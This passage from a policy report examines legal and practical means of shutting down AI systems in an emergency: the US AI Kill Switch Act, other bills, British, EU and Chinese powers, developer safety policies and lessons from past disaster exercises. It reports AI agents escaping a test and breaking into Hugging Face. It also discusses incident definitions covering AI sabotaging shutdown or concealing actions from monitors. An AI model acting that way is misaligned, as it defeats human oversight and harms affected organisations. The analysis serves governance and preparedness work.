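Many people interpreted the June order in light of an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. When the export order came, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

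Courts have disagreed on whether this was punishment. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling may not be final, because a full appeals court can agree to rehear a case decided by a panel of its judges.

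These rulings show that a company can have reasonable grounds to suspect that the June order was retaliation, though they do not prove that it was. Such suspicion makes an emergency harder to handle. A developer that expects the government to use its reports against it has a reason to report less. And if officials later order a shutdown because an AI really has escaped, the public may assume that they are retaliating again.

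The dispute also exposes a contradiction in US policy. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, directs national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that finds its model misbehaving might therefore need permission before switching it off for the military. Yet proposals in Congress would require developers to keep a working off switch. The agencies could resolve this by approving certain emergency shutdowns in advance.

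### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, is the most direct attempt to create a shutdown power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The secretary of homeland security would give the order through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary could then order the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the model from running or shut it down, as long as the order was proportionate. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had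 obeyed. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

Four kinds of event would count as a covered incident, if they happened outside structured testing:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
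- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs

The last of these is very broad. It covers any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and the bill's examples include a system changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights. Read literally, it would also cover an agent that buys something when its user only wanted a price. The Reuters article *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarised it as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend, but the bill's text does not require any risk, whereas RAND's definition of loss of control requires potentially catastrophic consequences.

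The drafters may have wanted a low threshold so that officials could act before anyone was hurt, and the proportionality requirement should rule out a national shutdown over an unwanted purchase. Still, the wording is so broad that restraint depends almost entirely on one official's judgement.

The bill is oddly narrow in other ways. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and only companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. In the invented emergency that Colgan and colleagues describe, the mid-sized firm that runs the agent would be far too small to be covered. The developer might well be covered, but it doesn't control the agent, so the government could give orders only to a company that couldn't carry them out. The bill also gives the government no power over the data centre.

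The bill might not have covered the July break-in either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test exception ended when the agents left the test, since the bill describes red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". It would be better for the bill to say whether the exception still applies after an escape, so that a judge does not have to decide during the next one.

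Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism applies only partly to the Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain the technical means of shutdown and let inspectors check compliance. The bill does not cover the power supply or the building.

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes the kill switch bill as policy inspired by science fiction. A hacker who gained control of a compulsory switch could take down a model that hospitals rely on. Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when this would be justified. The New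 York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that even the head of Hugging Face stopped short of supporting the bill, although he wanted companies to have to report attacks by AI agents publicly.

### Bills that would block a dangerous model

Other proposals in Congress would give the government a say before a model is released to the public. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under three of them, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange for advanced models to be evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones.

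| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down a model | In a House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | The same, with less prescriptive rules | Original bill introduced in July; revision published only as a summary |
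| MONITOR Act | Require government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate |

None of these is law. Three members of the House announced the first of the Commerce Department schemes on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A discussion draft followed within about two weeks.

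On the same day, Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), published a summary of her revised version of the bill. The original would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. The revision would keep more protective state laws and override only the weaker ones. This matters for emergencies because a state with stricter rules may learn of a problem before the federal government does.

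A power to block a model's release differs from a power to stop a running system, and would have done little in July, when the problem came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had not released. But the two powers would work best together, because a regulator that had already tested a model and knew the engineers who built it would be much better placed to judge an alarm about it.

Senators have not agreed on a bill. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also have given AI companies a duty of care and overridden state laws. Two weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Lieu hopes to pass his own bill before the current Congress ends. If he fails, he can try again from a stronger position in January, when he joins the leadership of a House that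 his party will control.

California's SB 53 is in force but gives no official the power to shut down a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the models they controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Broader powers in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 could cover an AI emergency, although it wasn't written for one. It lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Threats to human welfare include disruption of money, energy, communications or health services. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could, including taking over property, so the government could probably use them to order a data centre to disconnect a customer.

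The act sets strong limits on ministers. They must show that the need is urgent and that existing law might not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. The regulations cannot ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act.

The government did not use these powers even for Covid, partly because it had time to pass a new law. Some lawyers thought it should have used them as a stopgap while Parliament examined the Coronavirus Bill properly. A stopgap would suit an AI emergency quite well, but officials would be using the powers for the first time, under great pressure. Britain also cannot order an American company to switch off a server in Virginia.

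The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, proposed a more specific power. As introduced, the bill would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers direct regulated companies to take particular steps when national security is at risk. A minister could use such a direction against one data centre without declaring a national emergency.

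The European Union has the clearest existing legal power over AI models. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Goryachev, who writes about AI for businesses, notes that the power has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

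The procedure resembles a product recall more than an emergency stop. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider normally has at least 10 working days to put its case, though the Commission can skip this when the matter is urgent. The article also concerns models on the European market, so it is doubtful whether it covers a model that a developer uses only internally. The procedure would probably work well against a released model with a dangerous flaw, but it would be too slow against agents that spread overnight unless officials had rehearsed the urgent route.

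### Is abuse or delay the greater danger?

So far, the evidence that emergency powers are misused is stronger than the evidence that legal delays cause harm. The June order cut off everyone's access to two models on the basis of disputed facts, and the Energy Department used an emergency power to keep open a coal plant that regulators thought unnecessary. By contrast, OpenAI did not need an order to stop its agents in July. Its delays happened because people misread the situation or lacked a list of what was running, and a new power for the secretary of homeland security would not have fixed either problem.

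This comparison can mislead, however, because governments have used emergency powers for centuries, while AI agents have been escaping from tests for less than a year. A developer might well hesitate if an uncertain warning called for switching off its most profitable model. If the agent were still spreading meanwhile, a government without a usable power to order a shutdown could lose hours looking for one.

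Without a shutdown law, officials can still abuse other powers. In June, the Commerce Department had no law designed for shutdowns, so it used export controls, which involved no public standard or fixed procedure. Rozenshtein and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, both want Congress to set up a proper framework, and Amodei has asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A well-drafted law could reduce both dangers, provided it also stopped officials from using the looser powers whenever the new one was inconvenient.

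### Safeguards worth the trouble

The most valuable safeguard is probably a short time limit. An order that lapses after 48 hours gives engineers time to investigate without letting one official keep a model offline indefinitely. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders. An earlier example used an invented figure of $30 million a day for the cost of withdrawing a model. At that rate, a mistaken order would cost $60 million if it lapsed after two days, but $150 million if the company appealed at once and waited the full five days the bill allows for a reply.

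A time limit achieves little if the official who gave the order can also renew it. The order that kept the Campbell plant open could last at most 90 days, but the Energy Department renewed it in August 2025 and again in November. The British approach of making Parliament approve the regulations is better, but a legislature may be too slow for a 48-hour order, so a judge would be more practical. The secretary could act alone for the first two days, then would need a court to agree that the danger continued.

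Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the appeal would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Making companies obey first is sensible, since an AI agent can do a lot of harm while an order is being disputed. But treating silence as refusal lets the secretary defeat an appeal by not looking at the evidence. It would be fairer to let the order lapse if nobody defends it.

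Definitions should be narrower for stronger measures. An official might need only reasonable suspicion to suspend a few accounts, but need evidence of serious and spreading harm to shut down a model for everyone. The law should also specify what right a company has to keep operating a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* gives similar advice for licensing, where courts might strike down a scheme that doesn't make clear when a company's entitlement begins.

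People who obey an order need protection from lawsuits. In the 2000s, Mirant ran its power station near Washington under an emergency federal order, and Virginia fined it for the resulting pollution. Congress changed the law in 2015 so that obeying such an order no longer counts as breaking environmental rules. The Kill Switch Act contains no such protection. A new law should protect developers that obey an order, and data-centre operators that isolate a machine after a verified warning. It should not protect gross carelessness, or operators would have no reason to check whether a warning is real.

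The act also does not require anyone to practise a shutdown. A company could have a shutdown capability on paper for years before discovering that it did not work. Goryachev reports that companies often ask who is allowed to turn off an agent at 11 p.m. on a Saturday, and how long it would take. The second question is harder to answer unless somebody has tried it. A useful drill would include the lawyers and measure how long they took to produce a valid order, get it to the right person at the data centre, and convince that person it was genuine.

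## What have governments and developers prepared so far?

Officials who have the power to order a shutdown still need a plan for using it. The American, British and Chinese governments have all published documents about AI emergencies, though much of their content is advice to companies. We can roughly judge how much such a document would help in an emergency by asking what it covers, who is responsible for it, what actions it can trigger, and whether anyone has tested it.

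### American plans before July 2026

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. The playbook describes what information about attacks on AI systems CISA would like companies to share voluntarily, and what the agency will do with it. CISA's definition of an incident treats the AI system as the victim, so the playbook is little help when AI agents are the attackers, as they were in July 2026.

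NIST's guide to computer-security incidents, the standard one in the United States, has a similar gap. NIST revised it in 2025, but *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) still describes it as guidance for cybersecurity incidents. The paper points out that AI can play other parts in an incident, such as helping an attacker write more convincing phishing messages.

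The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "prudent planning" so that a failure of AI does little damage to critical services (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). The plan assigned NIST to work with industry to include AI in standards and response frameworks. It also called for changes to federal agencies' cyber incident playbooks so that security chiefs would consult their agency's AI officials.

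NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026 and published a report on it in November. The report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists updating the standard guide as future work, along with clarifying which responsibilities belong to developers, deployers and users. Fifteen months after the Action Plan, NIST had a good account of what the guide lacked but had not yet updated the guide.

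### What Washington has done since

The July break-in at Hugging Face produced faster results. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) jointly issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI) because President Trump ordered the government on 29 September to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the order.

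Some of the recommendations in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) cover things that went wrong at OpenAI. The document recommends that developers limit communication between agents to intended channels, and assume that agents will often find and exploit weak spots. It also recommends that developers set up a way for outsiders to report an incident to them, which would have helped Hugging Face, and that they verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents, which OpenAI did not do thoroughly enough in early July.

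The agencies also defined a new kind of incident, in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or controls. This definition fits the July events well and also covers actions outside computing, such as an unauthorised payment. It excludes cases where an agent follows an intruder's hidden instructions, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. Responders may not know for days which kind of case they face, so developers would benefit from using the same first steps for both.

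*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want developers to write shutdown policies and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project. Requiring an executive's involvement is sensible for a restart, but it could delay a pause by hours if the executive is asleep, and it would conflict with OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause work when they cannot quickly dismiss an alert.

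The agencies also warn developers against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that this had become normal practice because people could not read so much data. Human reviewers can't replace the monitors at this scale, but developers can add technical limits that work even if the monitors miss something, such as allowing an agent to contact only a short list of addresses.

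The biggest omission concerns triggers. The agencies advise each developer to set criteria and severity scores for incidents, but list severity scores as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, two developers could score the same escape very differently, and a federal official hearing from both would have trouble comparing the scores.

The White House has created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It is unclear what the task force could do to a company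 that didn't report one. The administration prefers cooperation to regulation, and it announced an accord with the industry on the day of the renaming (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

Neither of the task force's leaders runs an agency that responds to emergencies. CISA is such an agency, but the White House left it out of public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure. CISA is still active on AI. It co-wrote the October practices, and its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes how it responded to numerous intrusions, including at federal agencies, in which attackers used AI agents. The document mostly recommends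 ordinary cyber defence, since the agents make attacks faster and more numerous without changing the methods.

| US arrangement | What it covers | Who owns it | What it can set in motion | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA playbook, January 2025 | Attacks on AI systems | CISA and companies that take part | Voluntary sharing of information | CISA drew on two exercises when writing it |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | AI in existing incident response | NIST, CISA and other agencies | Changes to guidance | Nothing yet to test |
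| Key practices, October 2026 | Agents that break their operator's controls | Each developer | A developer's own shutdown | Developers should run drills |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Cybersecurity risks from AI, among others | Intelligence director and trade commission chairman | Requests to developers for reports | Unclear |

None of these establishes who would lead the federal response if AI agents were spreading through several companies today. During Covid, the government replaced the lead agency five days after confirming its role.

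### Britain: strong on research

British ministers accept that humans could lose control of AI systems. One of them, Kanishka Narayan, said in December 2025 that this possibility "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention", according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate the next month. In October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, said that his agency and others should be thinking about AI systems that evade human control, though he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios".

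The government's main asset is the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. Its control team designs ways to stop an AI system from undermining its overseers, for example by having people check actions that a monitor has flagged. Another team funds research on aligning AI systems with human intentions. A separate government unit, the Central AI Risk Function, works with the institute to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks.

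In an emergency, the institute's staff could probably tell ministers more about a misbehaving model than anyone outside the company that made it, but they could not order the company to do anything. The government said in January 2025 that it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, but a year later it had published no AI safety bill. It had also commissioned the RAND report by Somani and colleagues. Its planning is at an early stage, since it still needs advice on how to define loss of control.

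Chatham House proposes giving such institutes a formal role in crisis response. The institutes get much of their access to models through agreements with developers, who might share less with a body that could shut them down. The institutes would avoid this problem if they gave advice and another body gave the orders.

Britain's 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that makes other dangers worse. Each acute risk, such as a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid, gets its own worst-case scenario for departments to plan for. The government has since published a separate analysis of chronic risks. It also keeps a classified assessment that is fuller than the public register and may include an AI scenario.

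### China: a complete system with a gap at the top

China already had a general emergency system that could include AI. Officials built it in the early 2000s and call it "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan is a set of written emergency plans, from national to local, and the three systems are the institutions, procedures and laws that support them. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, limiting the harm once one has begun, and rebuilding. Officials also grade most emergencies by severity, which helps decide which level of government takes charge.

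This system makes it clearer who is in charge than anything in Washington or London does. Zhang and colleagues credit it with defining responsibilities clearly and mobilising resources quickly. China added AI to its national plan in February 2025, and two months later President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

A national standards committee, TC260, then added some detail. Its guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025, sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what a provider should do in each of the four phases. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. However, the guidelines are only guidance, and Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules focus mainly on harmful content and ordinary security problems, with much less attention to an AI system copying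 itself from one data centre to another.

Zhang and colleagues propose to fill this gap by requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and keep a frontier safety policy. In such a policy, a developer promises specific safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a given dangerous ability. They also suggest direct channels between developers and the authorities, and ask cloud companies to watch for AI systems replicating themselves.

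The proposal would mostly strengthen the two phases before an emergency, where effort may do the most good. The response phase would still depend on developers and cloud companies cooperating when asked. A developer's promise not to release a dangerous model would also do little to help an official who has to find a copy that is already running.

China had something like a small test in early 2026, when companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Its computer emergency team warned that the agent might misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators moved quickly to restrict OpenClaw in state-owned companies and government agencies, citing data security. They could do this because they control those organisations. But restricting a product people chose to install is much easier than containing an agent that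 spreads on its own.

Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, assumes that "incidents are inevitable". It worries that an organisation that cannot tell why its AI misbehaved will switch off far more than it needs to, so its framework assesses whether people can see what a system is doing and contain it. This is useful preparation for the milder end of a response ladder, where most incidents will probably fall.

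### Agreements in a drawer and telephones that may not ring

Even a good national plan depends on foreign governments when an emergency crosses borders. Chatham House recommends that states draft agreements now and keep them ready until a crisis makes them politically possible. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down the use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators. American officials had a full draft years before other governments were ready to accept one.

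Chatham House argues that for such a draft to work, states must settle the main obligations and wording beforehand, build it in modules they can match to the crisis, and know which existing bodies would enforce it. They can leave the hardest disputes, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each state gives up, until it is time to adopt the draft.

The Kigali amendment is an encouraging example, but it was slow. Its negotiators had years, and it took effect more than two years after they agreed on it. A draft treaty on AI could shape the rules that follow a disaster, which is Chatham House's main concern, but it would not get a server in another country switched off overnight. Leaving sovereignty until last also delays settling whether the other state will act on a foreign request, which an official would need to know in the first hour. A short protocol on that one point, between two countries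 that host a lot of computing power, might be more useful than a long treaty.

Chatham House also wants back-channels between decision-makers, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and Russia added a link for cyber incidents in 2013. But such links help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined.

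It is unclear whether any two governments have a tested crisis link for AI. They could use an existing military or diplomatic line, but the officials on either end might not know what a model's weights are, or whom to call at a cloud company. Contacts between technical experts may be faster. Chatham House cites the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world and specialists worked together outside the usual diplomatic channels.

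It therefore suggests rapid-response teams drawn from the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members already test models together. Allied countries trust each other enough to make this work soon. But China is not in the network, so the teams would be weakest if two rival governments each suspected the other of releasing the agent on purpose. An expert channel with China would be harder to set up but probably more valuable.

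### What developers promise once something has gone wrong

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to Zhang and colleagues. Most of the promises in these policies concern what a company will do before it releases a model. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous threshold. Nobody had been harmed, and the policy worked much as intended. The companies' promises about what they will do during an incident are less substantial and harder to find.

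Anthropic went furthest in the October 2024 version of its policy, which committed it to write and practise procedures, including emergency restrictions on access, for dealing with stolen weights and serious ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The policy has since changed a good deal. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company stopping alone would not solve the problem. That commitment was also about prevention, but its removal shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment before anyone needs it.

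Google DeepMind promises to share information with the authorities when a model reaches a critical level of ability. The "response plan" in its first framework, published in 2024, was a plan for responding to a worrying test result. A government might get a useful early warning from the promise to share information, but it would not learn who at Google could withdraw a model in the middle of the night.

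OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The company kept its incident response plan separate, and most of what the public knows about that plan comes from the account of its failure in July. OpenAI's later rules on misalignment are more specific about incidents than any of these frameworks.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This should produce more detail over time. But the law defines such incidents so narrowly that a company could comply with a procedure that would not have applied in July.

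Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have also agreed to warn one another about risks, and they share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this kind of continuous exchange from formal reports to a government and from the response itself. The distinction is useful because a company can share lessons conscientiously and still have nobody on duty with the authority to stop a test.

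### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights has far fewer options in an emergency. It can stop hosting the model, warn users, release a corrected version and ask download sites to remove the old one. But it cannot delete or change the copies that people already have, so anyone who wants the dangerous version can keep it. The developer therefore has full control over the model only until it releases the weights.

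Open-weight developers therefore have reason to publish especially careful plans, but Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face used in July, has not done so. The company, then called Zhipu, promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. Zhang and colleagues found that neither Zhipu nor the other two Chinese signatories had published one. In all, eight of the twenty signatories had broken the promise, so the failure was not limited to Chinese companies.

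In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made broader pledges at home, promising to test models throughout their life cycle and fix vulnerabilities promptly. A fix can reach everyone at once if the model runs on the company's own servers, but users who have downloaded the weights get it only if they install it.

An open-weight developer could still prepare for an emergency by keeping a list of the largest companies that host its models and by giving cloud operators a way to recognise a copy running on their machines. Together, these measures might remove most of the computing power available to an agent spreading through rented servers, though they would not stop a determined criminal with private hardware.

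### What may exist in secret

The plans described above are all public, and governments have good reasons to keep some plans private. Since the Cold War, American presidents have kept draft emergency orders, known as presidential emergency action documents, which the government has never published. Some might now concern AI. The NSA, MI5 and their Chinese counterparts may also have worked out how they would disable an AI agent abroad, but they would be unlikely to announce it. Developers do not want a thief or a future model to learn exactly which alarm triggers which response.

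Government plans may be secret, so the public record cannot show that a government has none. It is better evidence about the parts of a plan that depend on outsiders. A government can decide in secret who will advise the president, but it cannot secretly prepare a data centre's night staff to recognise a genuine order or a hospital to operate without its AI model. Anyone can check whether that preparation has happened by asking the people who would need it.

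## What do exercises reveal, and are their lessons used?

Exercises test preparation better than asking people whether they are prepared, because people have to show what they would do. A data-centre manager may believe that the night staff would recognise a genuine shutdown order, then learn that they wouldn't when someone phones them during an exercise. But officials may not fix the faults an exercise finds. They rehearsed a flood in New Orleans and a severe pandemic before the real ones happened, found many of the weaknesses that mattered, and left most of them unfixed.

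### From discussion to live drill

The main kinds of exercise differ in how much people actually do.

| Kind | What people do | What it can test | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision game (an hour or two) | Answer questions about a short written crisis | How people judge thin evidence | Whether anyone could carry out the decision |
| Tabletop exercise (hours to a day) | Talk through their decisions | Who decides, and where two organisations' plans conflict | Speed, tools and supplies |
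| Drill (minutes to hours) | Carry out one real task, such as revoking an agent's passwords | Whether the task works, and how long it takes | Whether people would choose it at the right moment |
| Functional exercise (a day or more) | Work at their usual desks while organisers feed in invented events | Workload, coordination and changes of shift | The real effects of their orders |
| Full-scale exercise (days) | Move real people and equipment, or switch real systems off | Most of the plan at once | The fear and harm of a real emergency |

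The more realistic kinds of exercise take much more time and many more people. A full-scale wargame can take a year or longer to plan, while a decision game takes little preparation (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*). Cyber Storm VIII, CISA's three-day simulated attack on critical infrastructure, needed more than 2,000 people from about 200 organisations (CISA, 2022).

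Tabletop exercises are popular because they are cheap, but they can make a plan look better than it is. Somebody says "we revoke the passwords" and the discussion moves on, whereas a drill might show that the only person authorized to revoke them is on holiday.

Live exercises carry their own risks. In January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile drill with a message that included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". One officer thought the attack was real and sent a warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to correct the warning. A developer that rehearses a shutdown should agree on a code word first, and practise on a test copy of the model before using the one its customers rely on.

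### The hurricane that officials had rehearsed

In July 2004, roughly 300 officials spent about a week in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, planning for Hurricane Pam, a fictional slow-moving storm that pushed water over the levees around New Orleans. The organisers estimated that it would kill more than 60,000 people.

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans 13 months after the Pam exercise. Some of the exercise's planning helped. Rescuers took people from rooftops to the nearest high ground, as officials had agreed, and doctors used the exercise's scheme for treating evacuees at staging areas. But officials had not finished planning the transport, and thousands of people waited for days at the Superdome and the convention centre for buses. A Senate committee heard in 2006 that one follow-up session had been delayed because FEMA would not provide the travel money, which was less than $15,000.

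The death toll was far below the estimate, largely because most residents left before the storm. Pam's organisers had wrongly assumed that only about a third would leave, but the exercise still identified the right tasks.

### Rehearsing the wrong week of a pandemic

About 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic in Britain in October 2016. Its report concluded that Britain's preparations were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and made 22 detailed recommendations. By mid-2020, officials had completed eight of them. They had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board in charge of the work did not meet for a year. One useful result was the draft law that became the Coronavirus Act.

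The exercise was also seriously flawed because it began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the virus was already widespread. Nobody had to decide whether to try to stop it in the first six weeks, so Cygnus repeated the main assumption of the influenza plan instead of testing it. A smaller exercise that February, called Alice, had been closer to the COVID-19 pandemic. Its players faced a coronavirus, MERS, and asked for more work on quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment.

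The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved 19 federal agencies and 12 states. In its scenario, travellers brought a new influenza from China, and 586,000 Americans died. The players found that federal agencies disagreed about who was in charge, that states did not know how to ask for equipment, and that the country could not make enough masks. Officials recorded these findings in a draft report that October. The first American Covid case came three months later, and in March 2020 the government was still changing its mind about which agency should lead.

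### Did the exercises fail, or the follow-up?

The failures were mostly in the follow-up rather than in the exercises themselves, though Cygnus failed in both. A better exercise wasn't needed to show that New Orleans lacked a plan for buses or that the United States lacked masks.

Governments can't fairly be expected to fix every problem in time. Three months is too short to build a mask industry, but long enough to decide which department leads. On the last afternoon of an exercise, planners could separate the problems that need only a decision from those that take longer to fix, and settle the first group before everyone leaves.

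Even a specific finding can go unused. In May 2016, the emergency services in Manchester held a live exercise for a terrorist attack. The police duty officer was overloaded and did not tell the other services about an important declaration. A year later, a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The duty officer was again overloaded and did not pass the declaration on, and fire crews took more than two hours to arrive. The public inquiry criticised the police for not fixing a problem they had seen in the exercise.

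Hallett's inquiry into Covid tried to make such neglect harder. She recommended a pandemic exercise for the whole United Kingdom at least every three years, with the findings published within three months and a plan of action within six. The government held one, called Pegasus, in autumn 2025. Its three main sessions covered the emergence of a new virus, attempts to contain it, and limiting the harm once containment had failed, so it included the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped. Hallett's deadlines are useful, but they apply to producing documents rather than carrying out what the documents recommend. After Cygnus, officials produced a report in nine months and still left most of the work undone.

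### American exercises on AI

CISA held the US government's first AI exercise with private companies in June 2024. The four-hour exercise included more than 50 specialists, some of them from Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that it helped officials and companies work out whom to contact at each other's organisations. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft of the agency's AI playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises.

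The finished playbook came out in January 2025, seven months after the first exercise, quick compared with Pam or Cygnus. But an exercise can improve a plan only for the kind of emergency it covers. Both exercises dealt with cyber incidents involving an AI-enabled system, and the playbook has the same narrow focus.

On 30 January 2025, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, gathered public safety officials, federal staff and AI experts at an operations centre in Fairfax County, Virginia, for an exercise on AI threats to emergency response. The scenarios used AI tools that already existed, according to the group's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025). One problem was a flood of false calls. The group's *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (2025) raises the question of whether firefighters should still send a full crew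 to the tenth report of a burning building if the previous nine were fake. The group's director called the exercise a "wake-up call" for government, which is weak evidence because he was campaigning for stronger AI rules. But the question about the tenth call is a good one, and a fire chief could write a rule for it without waiting for Congress.

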